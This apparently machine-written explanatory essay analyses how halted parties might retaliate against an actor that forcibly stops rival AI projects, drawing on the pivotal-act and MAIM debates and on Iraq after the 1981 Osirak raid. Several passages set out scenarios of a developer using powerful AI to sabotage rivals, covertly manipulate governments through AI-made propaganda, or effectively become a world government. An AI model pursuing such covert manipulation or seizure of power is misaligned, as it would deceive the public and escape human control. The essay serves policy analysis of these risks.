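# Expected retaliation against an actor that forcibly halted rival AI projects

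## What a forced halt is, and why handing over power afterwards is risky

Some people who study the dangers of artificial intelligence expect that developers will eventually build systems too capable for anyone to control, and that one careless developer would be enough to cause a catastrophe. A few of them have concluded that whoever first builds a safe system that capable should use it to halt rival projects. An actor that did so might promise to give up its power once the danger had passed. But some of the governments, companies and researchers it had stopped might then want revenge. Fear of that revenge would give the actor a reason to keep its power, even if nobody ever retaliated.

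### Pivotal acts and forced halts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, argues for a step of this kind in *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. He calls it a pivotal act, meaning a single very large task, done with a powerful AI, that prevents other people from building an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that destroys the world. An AGI is an AI that performs most mental tasks at least as well as the most competent humans.

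Yudkowsky's usual example is "burn all GPUs". GPUs, or graphics processing units, are chips that do many simple calculations at once. Training an AI model requires this, so AI developers fill data centers with GPUs and similar chips. Yudkowsky uses the example to indicate how much power an actor would need to stop everyone else, and he calls it a "mild overestimate". He does not advocate burning GPUs.

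He sets such a demanding standard because he assumes the technology will spread. GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so if the leading developers merely held back, weaker ones would reach the same capabilities later. In his illustration, two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, five others can too. He concludes that no act mild enough to be safe would stop them all. It also follows that destroying the chips once would not be enough, since factories would make more. The actor would have to keep watch for as long as the danger lasted, so it could hold extraordinary power for years before the question of giving it up arose.

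Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, accepts in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) that a safe first AGI would not protect the world if other projects continued unchecked, but he denies that the first developer must therefore attack them. He argues that it could instead win support for regulation by showing outsiders what its systems can do. He also argues that a developer that plans to shut down its competitors by force frightens them into taking more risks long before it acts.

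A forced halt stops other parties' AI projects without their consent. The state, company or coalition that carries it out is the halting actor. The term "forced halt" overlaps only partly with "pivotal act". A state that wrecks one rival's data center has carried out a forced halt, but hardly a pivotal act, since other projects continue. Smaller halts like this are central to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. A state can carry out such a threat without first gaining supremacy, so it has none to hand back afterwards.

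Sharing the work among many actors does not settle the matter of consent either. In his later essay *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch prefers a "pivotal process", in which several states and companies each make part of the change. His example is a network of devices that would disable any equipment apparently running a rogue AI. Yudkowsky replied by asking what would happen to countries that refused to let anyone monitor their computers. A coalition that overrides such a refusal has also carried out a forced halt, and the country that refused has its own grievance.

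### Sabotage, seizure and bans

Sabotage damages or destroys the means of building AI. It ranges from tampering with a rival's computer systems, which the victim may mistake for a fault, to an open strike on a data center. Seizure takes away chips, buildings, or the weights of a trained model, which are the numbers that store what it has learned. A ban makes the work illegal and penalizes anyone who continues, but leaves the equipment in place. A halting actor might impose a ban through its own laws or through a treaty that weaker states sign under pressure. It could also combine these methods, such as by wrecking the largest data centers and then forbidding anyone to rebuild them.

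The method used to halt a project affects what the halted party can later ask for. It can demand the return of seized chips or the lifting of a ban, but nobody can give back a destroyed machine or a dead engineer. The method also affects secrecy, since a saboteur may hope to stay unknown, while an actor that seizes property or enforces a ban has to reveal its identity.

Halted parties come in three kinds:

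- States lose a source of military and economic strength, and the halt may humiliate them besides. They have armed forces, intelligence services, courts and control over trade.
- Companies lose property, investment and future profits. They can sue, lobby governments, or refuse to deal with the halting actor.
- Researchers lose their work and perhaps their careers, and a physical attack could cost some of them their lives. Few could do much damage alone, but they carry the knowledge needed to start again, and they can testify, campaign or offer their skills to a government with a grudge.

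These kinds overlap in practice. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, cite evidence that Chinese military researchers saw the capabilities of Google DeepMind, a private firm, as an extension of American state power. A government that thinks this way may treat the ruin of a company as an attack on the country. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) raises but does not settle the question of whether AI companies and scientists become lawful targets in wartime if their systems help an army fight.

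### The handover problem

The handover is when the halting actor gives up the extraordinary power that made the halt possible. Until then, a halted party has little to gain by striking back. Patell and Guest discuss an extreme form of such power, a "decisive strategic advantage", which they define as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes in every sphere indefinitely. They note that an actor has this advantage only if it can reduce the expected harm from a retaliatory attack to below disastrous levels, and they doubt that AI will make this possible. If it does, the halted parties' obedience will not show that they have forgiven the halt, because they will obey either way.

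Handing over power gives the halted parties back the means to act, and they will still remember the halt. Courts the halting actor could once ignore may summon its officials, and governments it could once intimidate may impose sanctions or rearm. The halting actor can foresee this, so it will stay in charge if the harm it expects after stepping down looks worse than the burden of staying. The halted parties can foresee that too, so they have a reason to resist the halt from the start, before temporary rule becomes permanent.

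A promise by the halted states and companies to leave the halting actor alone would be hard to trust, because they would make it while weak and have to keep it once they were strong. Political scientists have found the same problem in the fall of dictatorships. An opposition has a strong incentive to promise a dictator safety if he leaves, and then to punish him once he has gone. Albertus and Menaldo (2014), in *Dealing with Dictators*, add that democracy may bring to power people who took no part in the bargain and feel even less bound by it. After a forced halt, those people would be the next government of a halted state or the new owners of a halted company.

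Patell and Guest describe two versions of this difficulty for the reverse case, in which a country about to gain overwhelming power makes a promise to its rivals. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a penalty large enough to enforce a promise today may be trivial once the balance of power has changed. The second, the type shift problem, is that intentions change as new people take office and existing officials come to want different things. Both problems also apply to a halted party that regains its strength.

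Fear of punishment seems to make some rulers stay in power. In *Leaders, exile, and the dilemmas of international justice*, written for OpenGlobalRights, the political scientist Krcmaric finds that rulers responsible for mass atrocities have become less willing to go into exile now that it may end in prison. If this finding carries over to an actor that halted rival AI projects, one that had killed people would find it harder to give up power than one that had only confiscated chips.

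Punishment is far from certain, however. Albertus and Menaldo examined 113 transitions to democracy between 1875 and 2004, and found that the last dictator suffered exile, prison or death in 19 of them. This was less common where the new democracy kept a constitution written under the dictatorship (5 of 54 cases) than where it did not (14 of 59). These counts cover only the first year out of office, so they miss later cases such as the arrest of Augusto Pinochet in London in 1998, eight years after he gave up the presidency of Chile.

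The inherited constitutions worked by leaving the old rulers some power. Chile's let the armed forces choose their own commanders, and South Africa's transitional arrangements protected soldiers, police and civil servants from replacement. *Settling Old Scores* (Sutter 1995) similarly argues, on theoretical grounds, that a military government can give up office more safely than other rulers because it can step back in if its successors break the bargain. A halting actor might likewise keep the means to stop AI projects again. That would make it safer, but the halted parties could justifiably say that it had not fully handed over power.

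The comparison with dictators is weaker for a large state, which would still have its army, its wealth and perhaps its nuclear weapons after surrendering emergency powers, and which no one can send into exile. The comparison is much closer for the officials who ordered the halt, or for a private company that carried one out.

### Retaliation, rebuilding and deterrence

Retaliation is harm done to the halting actor because of the halt. It may involve military force, cyberattacks, prosecution, lawsuits, economic pressure, or exclusion from markets and institutions.

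Rebuilding is different from retaliation, and a party may do either without the other. A halted state that secretly buys new chips and rehires its engineers may defeat the purpose of the halt without harming the actor that imposed it. It may bear no ill will and simply want what it wanted before. Treating every restarted program as revenge will therefore overestimate how much revenge there is.

Deterrence is harder to distinguish from revenge, since both can involve the same missiles and sanctions. Deterrence aims to prevent the next attack. For example, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes that the United States commit in advance to responses such as sanctions if another country steals its AI models or attacks its AI infrastructure. Revenge is a response to a past attack. McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi (2017) argue in *‘Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It’* that people seek revenge for the satisfaction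 they expect from striking back, and that this is why the threat of it deters so well. They also distinguish revenge from tit-for-tat, which is less emotional and more proportionate.

A rough way to tell deterrence from retaliation is to ask whether a government would still act if it were sure that no further attack was coming. If it would, it is retaliating, whether in anger or to obtain redress; otherwise it is deterring. This matters for the handover because an actor that has really given up the power to halt others leaves them less to deter, so it mostly has to fear revenge and claims for compensation. Motives are usually mixed, though, and governments seldom state them honestly.

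### Expected retaliation as a sum

Whether a halting actor can afford to step down depends on how much retaliation it should expect in total. For each halted party, that is the product of four factors, and the total is the sum over all parties:

Expected retaliation = Σ (*b* × *g* × *a* × *h*)

- *b*, for blame, is the chance that the party holds the halting actor responsible for the halt.
- *g*, for grievance, is the share of the party's original grievance that remains at the time in question, from one (all of it) down to zero.
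- *a*, for action, is the chance that the party, if its grievance were still at full strength, would be both able and willing to act on it.
- *h*, for harm, is the damage it would do if it acted, in a unit that allows comparison between parties.

Because the factors multiply, a party adds almost nothing to the total if any factor is close to zero. A furious company with no court to sue in adds little, and so does a powerful state that has stopped caring. The products are then added together, so one strong and bitter state may outweigh thousands of researchers. If a government takes up the claim of one of its companies, the damage should be counted only once.

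Blame depends on whether others can identify who was responsible. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* warns that AI may make it impossible to identify them confidently. That would lower *b* for covert sabotage, although an innocent country might be blamed instead. Even if the sabotage stayed secret, a public handover would largely reveal who was responsible, because the actor would be giving up the power to stop every AI project on Earth.

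Time can raise or lower the other factors. Waiting may let a grievance fade, but it may also let a halted party recover its strength, and years of continued rule may create new grievances. The formula oversimplifies by treating a party with half its grievance left as half as likely to act, when a party may do nothing about its anger for decades and then suddenly act on it. The sum also doesn't show how the risk is spread. A tiny chance of nuclear war and a near-certain run of lawsuits could produce the same figure, although no government would regard the two as equal.

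### Why precedents are needed

Nobody has forcibly halted the world's AI projects, so nobody has observed any of the four factors directly. Writers on AI disagree about whether governments would retaliate at all, and any numerical estimate needs a firmer basis than their intuitions. The historical precedents are only partly similar: attacks on weapons programs, confiscated or destroyed property, and bans that victors imposed after wars.

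A precedent is most useful when an outsider stopped a valuable program or enterprise against its owners' will. The owners should have survived, known or strongly suspected who did it, and later had some means of retaliating. The record should also cover years or decades, since a victim that did nothing in the first year may only have been too weak to act. It helps if the victim had few other quarrels with the attacker, because when two states were already enemies, a later attack may have little to do with the halt.

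Hardly any case meets all of these conditions, and the most important one, that the attacker later gives up its power, is the rarest. States that bomb a reactor do not normally give up their air force afterwards. Most precedents therefore show how a halted party behaves towards an attacker that is still strong, and only the end of an enforced ban comes close to a handover. AI also differs from the older technologies in these precedents. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count. So a halting actor might be unsure, on the day it stepped down, whether its rivals had really stopped.

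## What writers on AI expect the halted parties to do

Predictions about how halted parties would react come mainly from two debates. AI safety researchers have argued online about a single developer that stops everyone else, and security analysts have argued about states that sabotage each other's projects. Both groups concentrate on the first reaction and say much less about what the halted parties would do years later, which is what an actor planning a handover most needs to know.

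### A developer that stops everyone else

In the discussion of his 2022 post on pivotal act intentions, Critch told his critics that they were judging the act as if nothing led up to it, and ignoring the panic that preparations for it would cause in other laboratories and institutions.

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, accepted that such plans cause trouble but thought Critch should instead ask whether a developer acting alone would do more to prevent human extinction than governments acting together. He believed the lone developer was several orders of magnitude more likely to carry out the act, even allowing for how others would react, but gave no calculation. His main evidence was gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter viruses in ways that can make them more dangerous. The world has not banned this research, even though people know what plagues look like and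 no great profits depend on it, so he saw little hope of a joint ban on dangerous AI. Yudkowsky made the same comparison when Critch suggested that humanity develop ways to destroy AI hardware in an emergency. He called this obviously impossible in real life and told Critch to try first for a ban on gain-of-function research, which should be far simpler.

Another commenter wrote that after the developer melted the GPUs, every government on Earth would consider it an enemy and would destroy it immediately unless it could defend itself. Countries would then rebuild the GPU factories and carry on as before, but with more hostility. To survive, the developer would need an AI able to defeat every army in the world, and would probably also have to become the government or bring the existing governments under its influence.

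Wentworth agreed that melting the GPUs would not be enough, but he denied that a halt had to anger governments. As illustrations rather than realistic plans, he suggested that an AI might produce propaganda that turned people against dangerous projects, or build tiny machines that destroyed GPUs, resisted eradication and did almost nothing else. The commenter replied that people would find ways to build chips that the machines did not recognize as GPUs, and that propaganda powerful enough to change every government's policy would be another way of ruling the world. The commenter concluded that any halt big enough to work would turn the developer into a world government.

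Propaganda would reduce expected retaliation because governments that believed they had chosen a ban themselves would have nobody to punish for it. This would work only while the manipulation stayed secret. If people later learned that an AI had manipulated them, they might resent it more than an open order, and the developer would by then have given up the means of persuading them otherwise.

A state could give a developer some protection, but perhaps not a small state. In an earlier online discussion of pivotal acts, one participant considered a developer that made an emergency pact with Singapore. The participant argued that major governments would be tempted to seize the AI and the team that built it, and that Singapore would be under great legal and diplomatic stress for having destroyed other people's valuable property. Someone replied that Singapore would be a much less attractive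 target for threats if its ally could find and melt any object it chose. That deterrent would last only until the handover, after which the ally could no longer melt anything and Singapore would still owe the owners for their property.

### States that sabotage each other

MAIM, the proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, assumes that states would fear a rival's pursuit of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone controlled such a system might overwhelm its rivals, and a state that lost control of one might doom them too. Rivals would therefore disable a threatening project before it succeeded, perhaps by covertly spoiling the training of its models and, if that failed, by striking its data centers. Because states would expect this response, none would attempt such a project. The clearest trigger for such action is what the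 proposal calls an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems develop their successors without human help.

MAIM relies on attacking first, unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, so Iran's reaction is a fair test of how MAIM would work.

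Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to come to accept sabotage of rival AI projects. Mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return, would have seemed absurd in 1930, and they think opinion on AI will shift in the same way once security officials understand what is at stake. A state could then justify sabotage as self-defense, both at home and abroad. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary published by RAND, an American research organization. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that those words better describe a bid for total dominance. Their argument may well persuade third countries, and so spare the attacker some sanctions and isolation. It is less likely to persuade the government that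 lost its data centers, which would probably deny having sought dominance.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that states would carry out a threat to sabotage a rival's AI project. Governments regard training an AI model as normal and firing missiles at a data center as unacceptable. They might also fear retaliation. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so a Chinese cyberattack on an American AI project could risk nuclear war. The United States could strengthen this deterrent by committing in advance to massive retaliation. The attack might also achieve little, since the victim could rebuild its data centers or move the training elsewhere.

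A defender of MAIM who commented on the article conceded much of this, calling it plausible, though destabilizing, that a state could protect its projects by threatening all-out retaliation. The defenders have a stronger answer on rebuilding. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the largest data centers give off too much heat to hide easily underground, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years. But as proof that a threat can work without precise limits, they also cite the American nuclear threat, since nobody has brought down the American power grid with a cyberattack. If that threat protects the grid, it might also protect American data centers from the sabotage they recommend.

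The two sides also disagree about attribution, the ability to identify who carried out an attack. Wildeford and Delaney say it helped make nuclear deterrence work and that AI may undermine it, because an advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and methods. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not need attribution, since the risk of sabotage discourages a project whoever the saboteur is. But they also want states to use limited sabotage to signal that a rival has crossed a line. That signal works only if the rival can tell who sent it, in which case the rival also knows whom to punish.

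Rehman and colleagues object that a state that gives up its AI program under threat loses about as much as one whose program is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by Mazarr, cites the same commentary for the point that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a determined rival, because it forces the rival to spend money on protection and steers it away from the riskiest methods. If the rival hardens its data centers and refuses to negotiate, others will know that it is hostile and can consider going further. Hendrycks and Khoja explain reasonably well how sabotage slows a program down, but they say little about how a sabotaged state behaves, because they treat each sign of defiance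 as a reason for another attack.

States may also attack the wrong target. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines that American spies see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is close to superintelligence, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service. The United States sabotages the project, and China retaliates. Arnold thinks such errors are likely because chips and data centers are easier to observe than new algorithms. He cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which surprised American officials in January 2025 with R1, a model that needed much less computing infrastructure than its American competitors. He also describes a spiral in which each side attacks early because it expects the other to do so.

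Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor intelligence would endanger any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that the inspections and regular talks they propose would reduce the danger. They are right that the uncertainty exists anyway, but a state with a policy of sabotage is more likely to attack because of a mistaken report. A country that lost a harmless project would also have an unusually strong grievance, because it could prove that the attacker was wrong.

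### Estimates of the risk

Political scientists call an attack preventive if it is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios in which AGI might provoke such an attack and conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms. The RAND version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

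Their framework has four variables: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes their description of the most dangerous case. Leaders might "roll the iron dice" if they believed that AGI would leave them at the mercy of enemies bent on their destruction, and that they could prevent this by force without starting a general war. In this framework, expected retaliation is a cost that deters attackers. A potential victim can also raise the cost less violently, by spreading its AI development over many protected data centers so that an attacker has to hit more of them.

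If this is right, historical cases will be somewhat misleading, because governments are more likely to attack when they expect a weak response. The record therefore probably contains fewer fierce responses than attacks on randomly chosen targets would have provoked. An actor that halted every AI project in the world could not select its targets this way, and would have to include the most dangerous ones.

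Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. In MAIM, by contrast, lagging states sabotage the leader. The halting actor in a pivotal act is much more like a leader defending its monopoly. Its victims would be weaker than it, so they would be less likely to retaliate until the handover.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* divides the case for MAIM into three steps, with China as the saboteur, and estimates the probability of each. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese sabotage will delay American AI development by at least six months. If the sabotage causes that delay, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back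 down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen.

Delaney's last figure is the most relevant here because it is an explicit guess about how a halted party would behave. He expects American voters to care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and he thinks the government could save face by citing its own safety worries. But leaders might think giving in would look weak, and hawks might prevail. The remaining 40% includes the possibility that the United States ignores the attacks and continues in underground or scattered data centers, so not all of it represents retaliation. Delaney offers these numbers as personal judgments, not as estimates based on historical frequencies.

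He also ranks the methods of sabotage from least to most severe: cyberattacks, sabotage by hired criminals, the assassination of leading researchers, missile strikes, and nuclear weapons. He thinks China is much less likely to use the harsher methods, partly because it would fear "fierce retaliation" for strikes on American soil. AI data centers also serve the wider economy and the armed forces, so the United States might see an attack on them as more hostile than China intended.

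### Proposals from 2026

Recent work has moved from predicting retaliation to planning for it. Mazarr now proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs, while making their own programs and societies harder to damage. He also wants each to keep a range of ways to retaliate, so that no attacker could expect to go unpunished. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience to deter conflict. If governments took this advice, an actor that forcibly halted their AI projects would face a response they had already prepared.

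Patell and Guest ask whether the strongest state could reassure the others. They note that researchers differ dramatically over the chance of preventive war, with Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and Burdette and Demelash at the low end. A rival that expected the United States to threaten its survival might risk even nuclear war to stop it. It might hold back if it were less sure of the threat, so a US promise not to threaten it could help without being perfectly credible.

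They analyze such a promise as a game. A leading state is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. It makes a promise of restraint, and breaking that promise would cost it an amount *m*. Its rival then decides whether to start a preventive war. If the rival does not, the leader gains overwhelming power and can exploit it, which is worth *V* to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one. Even an aggressive leader keeps its word if

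*m* ≥ *V*

If *m* is smaller, an aggressive leader makes the promise, waits until it is strong, and then breaks its promise. Spending money in advance to show goodwill does not help, because an aggressive leader would pay just as readily to avoid a war.

Patell and Guest suggest ways to raise *m*. A state might keep many of its AI chips in a foreign country and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host could seize or destroy them if the state broke its promise. They admit that an aggressive state might take the chips back by force, and that the power shift problem affects these deposits as well as other penalties.

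The condition also applies, in reverse, to a halted party that promises not to retaliate after a handover. For that party, *V* is the value of revenge or compensation, presumably much less than the value of dominating the world. A modest deposit might therefore be enough to make it keep its promise, if its leaders weigh revenge against what they would lose by it. Leaders who wanted revenge for its own sake might value it much more.

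### What the precedents can test

History can provide evidence on three questions about how victims behave, but it cannot settle the disagreements about AI itself, such as how quickly it will improve.

Writers differ on whether and how soon the halted parties would retaliate. The commenter who replied to Critch's post expected governments to strike immediately, and Mazarr and his colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Delaney thought that a great power would more likely back down. Retaliation would be easier to recognize as revenge if it came late, when the attacker could no longer strike.

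Precedents can also show whether secrecy protects the attacker. If it does, victims of covert sabotage should retaliate less than victims of open strikes, and their restraint should end when they learn who was responsible. A victim may also suspect the culprit from the start but keep quiet because a public accusation would oblige it to respond. Secrecy would then help by giving both sides an excuse to avoid a fight.

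It is hard to say whether a good reason for the halt would soften the response. One participant in the discussion of Critch's post compared a pivotal act to releasing a harmless virus that makes everyone immune to all other viruses, and thought that anyone who had such a virus should obviously release it. People could see the benefit of that virus as deaths from disease fell. The benefit of halting AI would be a catastrophe that never happened, so the halted parties could go on believing that there had been no danger. Delaney suggests that they would look at the attacker's own conduct instead. He expects the United States to escalate if China sabotages American AI while racing ahead with its own, and to be more willing to negotiate if China accepts limits too. The nuclear precedents are relevant here because some of the states that attacked other countries' nuclear programs had nuclear weapons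 themselves and kept them.

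## Iraq after the bombing of the Osirak reactor, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israel bombed an unfinished reactor near Baghdad to stop Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons, which many governments believed Israel already had. Iraq knew who was responsible because Israel announced the raid, and Saddam Hussein's government lasted almost 22 more years, so it had plenty of time to retaliate. But Iraq had considered itself at war with Israel since 1948, so anything it did to Israel after the raid may have had other causes.

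### The raid and Israel's reasons

Iraq had bought the Osirak research reactor from France. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium, a nuclear explosive that forms when uranium absorbs neutrons in a reactor. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which barred it from acquiring nuclear weapons and required it to admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

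Bennett Ramberg, a former State Department official, writes in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy* that Israel tried other methods before bombing the reactor. Its diplomats failed to persuade France not to sell the reactor to Iraq. In April 1979 explosions hit the French warehouse where the reactor's core was awaiting shipment. Assassins, presumably Israeli agents, also killed three scientists who worked on the project, but France and Iraq continued it.

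The raid took about two minutes. Ruys (2018) writes in the legal study *Israel’s Airstrike Against Iraq’s Osiraq Nuclear Reactor* that eight F-16 and six F-15 jets took part, that they destroyed a reactor worth $275 million, and that four people died, including a French technician. The National Security Archive, an American group that publishes declassified documents, gives a higher toll of ten Iraqi soldiers and one French engineer in a history published by Shafaq News as *Israeli Attack on Iraq’s Osirak 1981* (2021). Israel said it had chosen a Sunday to spare the foreign staff. Most of the 150 or so French and Italian technicians did have the day off, according to Kroeger (1981) in *Recap of Israel’s Attack on Iraq’s Nuclear Reactor, June 7, 1981*, a report for the news agency UPI.

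The next day Israel told the UN Security Council that it had acted in self-defense. It said that Iraq had intended the reactor to produce atomic bombs for use against Israel, that the reactor would soon have started running, and that bombing it after that would have spread lethal fallout over Baghdad. Prime Minister Menachem Begin told the public that without the raid "another Holocaust would have happened", as quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why Israel’s security doctrine won’t help it achieve strategic stability* (2025). He promised that Israel would not let any enemy develop weapons of mass destruction, a policy now called the Begin doctrine.

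Iraq called the raid premeditated aggression. Nearly all legal scholars considered it illegal, and Ruys agrees, because no Iraqi attack was imminent. Israel had acknowledged that Iraq could not have nuclear weapons before 1985.

### Condemnation without punishment

Iraq acknowledged the raid only after Israel announced it, about 24 hours after the bombing, according to a BBC report reprinted in the Macau Daily Times' *This day in history*. Once Israel had announced the raid, Iraq could no longer stay silent to avoid pressure for a response.

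Iraq then turned to the United Nations. On 19 June the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid, told Israel to refrain from more such attacks, and called on it to open its own nuclear facilities to the IAEA. Paragraph 6 of the Council's *Resolution 487 (1981)* also considered Iraq "entitled to appropriate redress for the destruction it has suffered", and noted that Israel had acknowledged responsibility. But the Council set no sum or deadline, appointed nobody to judge the claim, and imposed no sanctions. In November the General Assembly went further and asked all states to stop supplying Israel with arms, by 109 votes to 2, with only Israel and the United States against.

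The United States condemned Israel but did little to punish it. American diplomats worked with Iraq on the wording of the Security Council's condemnation, The Independent (2021) reported from declassified papers. Israel had used American aircraft, which by law it could use only in legitimate self-defense, so Washington suspended further F-16 deliveries. The administration then softened, according to Pulcini and Rabinowitz in the Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor*. Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger wanted a tough response, but Secretary of State Alexander Haig proposed to condemn Israel harshly and "draw the line on punishment". The deliveries resumed within months. In 1982, IAEA members voted to reject the credentials of Israel's delegation, and the American delegates walked out. The United States did not resume full participation until February 1983, after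 the agency had clarified Israel's status.

France lost a citizen and a valuable project in the raid. Its representative told the Security Council that nobody would build a reactor like Osirak to get a bomb. But France did not punish Israel much either, and it eventually stopped helping Iraq with the reactor. By December 1981 the French government had decided to supply a rebuilt reactor only with fuel that Iraq could not use in a weapon. It later declined to rebuild Osirak at all, although Saudi Arabia had agreed to help pay. The raid may not have caused this change, because François Mitterrand, who became president two weeks before it, already wanted stricter controls on nuclear exports.

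The National Security Archive's history records that Saddam and other senior officials thought the attack had benefited Iraq, because Iraq won widespread sympathy and almost everyone condemned Israel. This may have made it easier for Saddam to take no further action for the time being.

### Why Iraq did not strike back

Iraq was in no position to fight Israel in 1981. It had invaded Iran the previous September, and the war was going badly enough to threaten the government's survival. Iranian jets had bombed the same nuclear center in the first days of that war, though they did little damage, and Iraqi leaders suspected Iran and Israel of working together. Iraq has no border with Israel, and its missiles could not yet reach Israeli cities. An air raid would have risked aircraft Iraq needed against Iran and invited another attack from Israel's stronger air force.

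The war with Iran ended in August 1988. By then Iraq had extended the range of its Soviet-designed Scud missiles far enough to hit Israel, but it fired none at Israel for more than two years. In April 1990 Saddam threatened to burn half of Israel if it attacked Iraq. This was a deterrent threat, and the condition suggests that preventing another raid concerned him more than avenging Osirak.

Iraq finally fired on Israel in January 1991, after a US-led coalition began bombing Iraq to end its occupation of Kuwait. Iraq launched about 40 missiles at Israel over the following weeks, most of them at Tel Aviv and Haifa. In February it also aimed a few at Dimona, where Israel had built a reactor to make nuclear weapons, but they did not damage the reactor.

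Iraq had a strong strategic motive for firing missiles at Israel in 1991. If Israel had joined the war, Arab members of the coalition might have left rather than fight alongside it. That explains why the missiles came in 1991 and not in 1988, and why most of them were aimed at cities. The missiles fired toward the Israeli reactor at Dimona look like revenge for Osirak, but they may have been a response to the American bombing of Iraq's own nuclear center shortly before. There is little reason to think that Iraq would have attacked Israel in 1991 without the war over Kuwait.

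### The secret weapons program

Iraq's strongest reaction was to build a secret nuclear weapons program. Drawing on new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) concludes in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack triggered this program and that no such covert program had existed before. She describes Iraq's earlier work toward a bomb as "directionless and disorganized". In a 2010 article quoted in the New Statesman, she wrote that by September 1981, three months after the raid, Iraq had a clandestine program with its own organization, staff and funds and a clear mandate from Saddam.

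Figures for its growth come from the political scientist Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, an article of 2005:

| | Before the raid | After the raid |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 400 | 7,000 |
| Money | $400 million | $10 billion |

That is more than 17 times as many scientists and 25 times as much money. But Reiter does not date these figures, and the second set probably describes the program near its peak, up to a decade later. Fields, in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, writes that the program progressed only fitfully until 1987 because of organizational and scientific problems. The figures therefore show how much Iraq came to invest in the bomb, but not how much of that was a direct response to the raid.

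Saddam explained his reasons to Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, whom he had imprisoned before the raid and brought back to work in September 1981. In Reiter's account, Saddam asked why Israel could have nuclear weapons when Iraq could not, and said that Iraq would need something to deter future Israeli aggression. The first remark expresses a grievance about unequal treatment, while the second is a strategic argument that a leader could make without anger.

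Iraq also learned from the raid to hide its work. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the NPT, telling him, "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them." Inspectors could then confirm that the reactor was in ruins while Iraq enriched uranium elsewhere. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, showed the Iraqis how to disperse and disguise their factories, and how to build walls that would blow out in an explosion but leave the frame standing for quick repair. The program would have been much harder for an outsider to find and halt again.

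Some dispute that the program began with the raid. Saddam said publicly in 1975 that buying the French reactors was the first real step toward an Arab atomic bomb. According to Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist, Saddam ordered his scientists in December 1979 to build one in defiance of the NPT. Hamza is a disputed witness, and Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamal called him a "professional liar". But records that American forces captured after 2003 show Saddam telling his aides between 1978 and 1981 that Iraq needed nuclear weapons to confront Israel. He seems to have wanted a bomb before the raid but had done little to organize the work. The attack made the bomb urgent to him and ended foreign supervision, which made the work easier to conceal.

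### The scientists

The political scientist Jacques Hymans argues that attacks like the one on Osirak are "highly likely to engender a strong nationalist upsurge" among a country's scientific and technical staff. *Nuclear nationalism*, an opinion piece from TRT World, summarizes his argument that many Iraqi scientists had been reluctant to work on a weapon before 1981, and that gaining their commitment was worth more to Saddam than the reactor he had lost. One Iraqi Hymans quotes recalled that the bombing had infuriated many of them, and that they were "practically forming a line" to help end Israel's nuclear monopoly in the region.

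Imad Khadduri, who worked on the nuclear program, gives similar testimony in the Institute for Public Accuracy's *Israeli Attack on Iraqi Nuclear Facility Began Weapons Program*. Before 1981, he was certain that the program would not be used for military purposes, because the scientists did not trust Saddam with a nuclear weapon and refused to build him one. After the bombing, he says, they were "so angry that we were ready to work on a military program".

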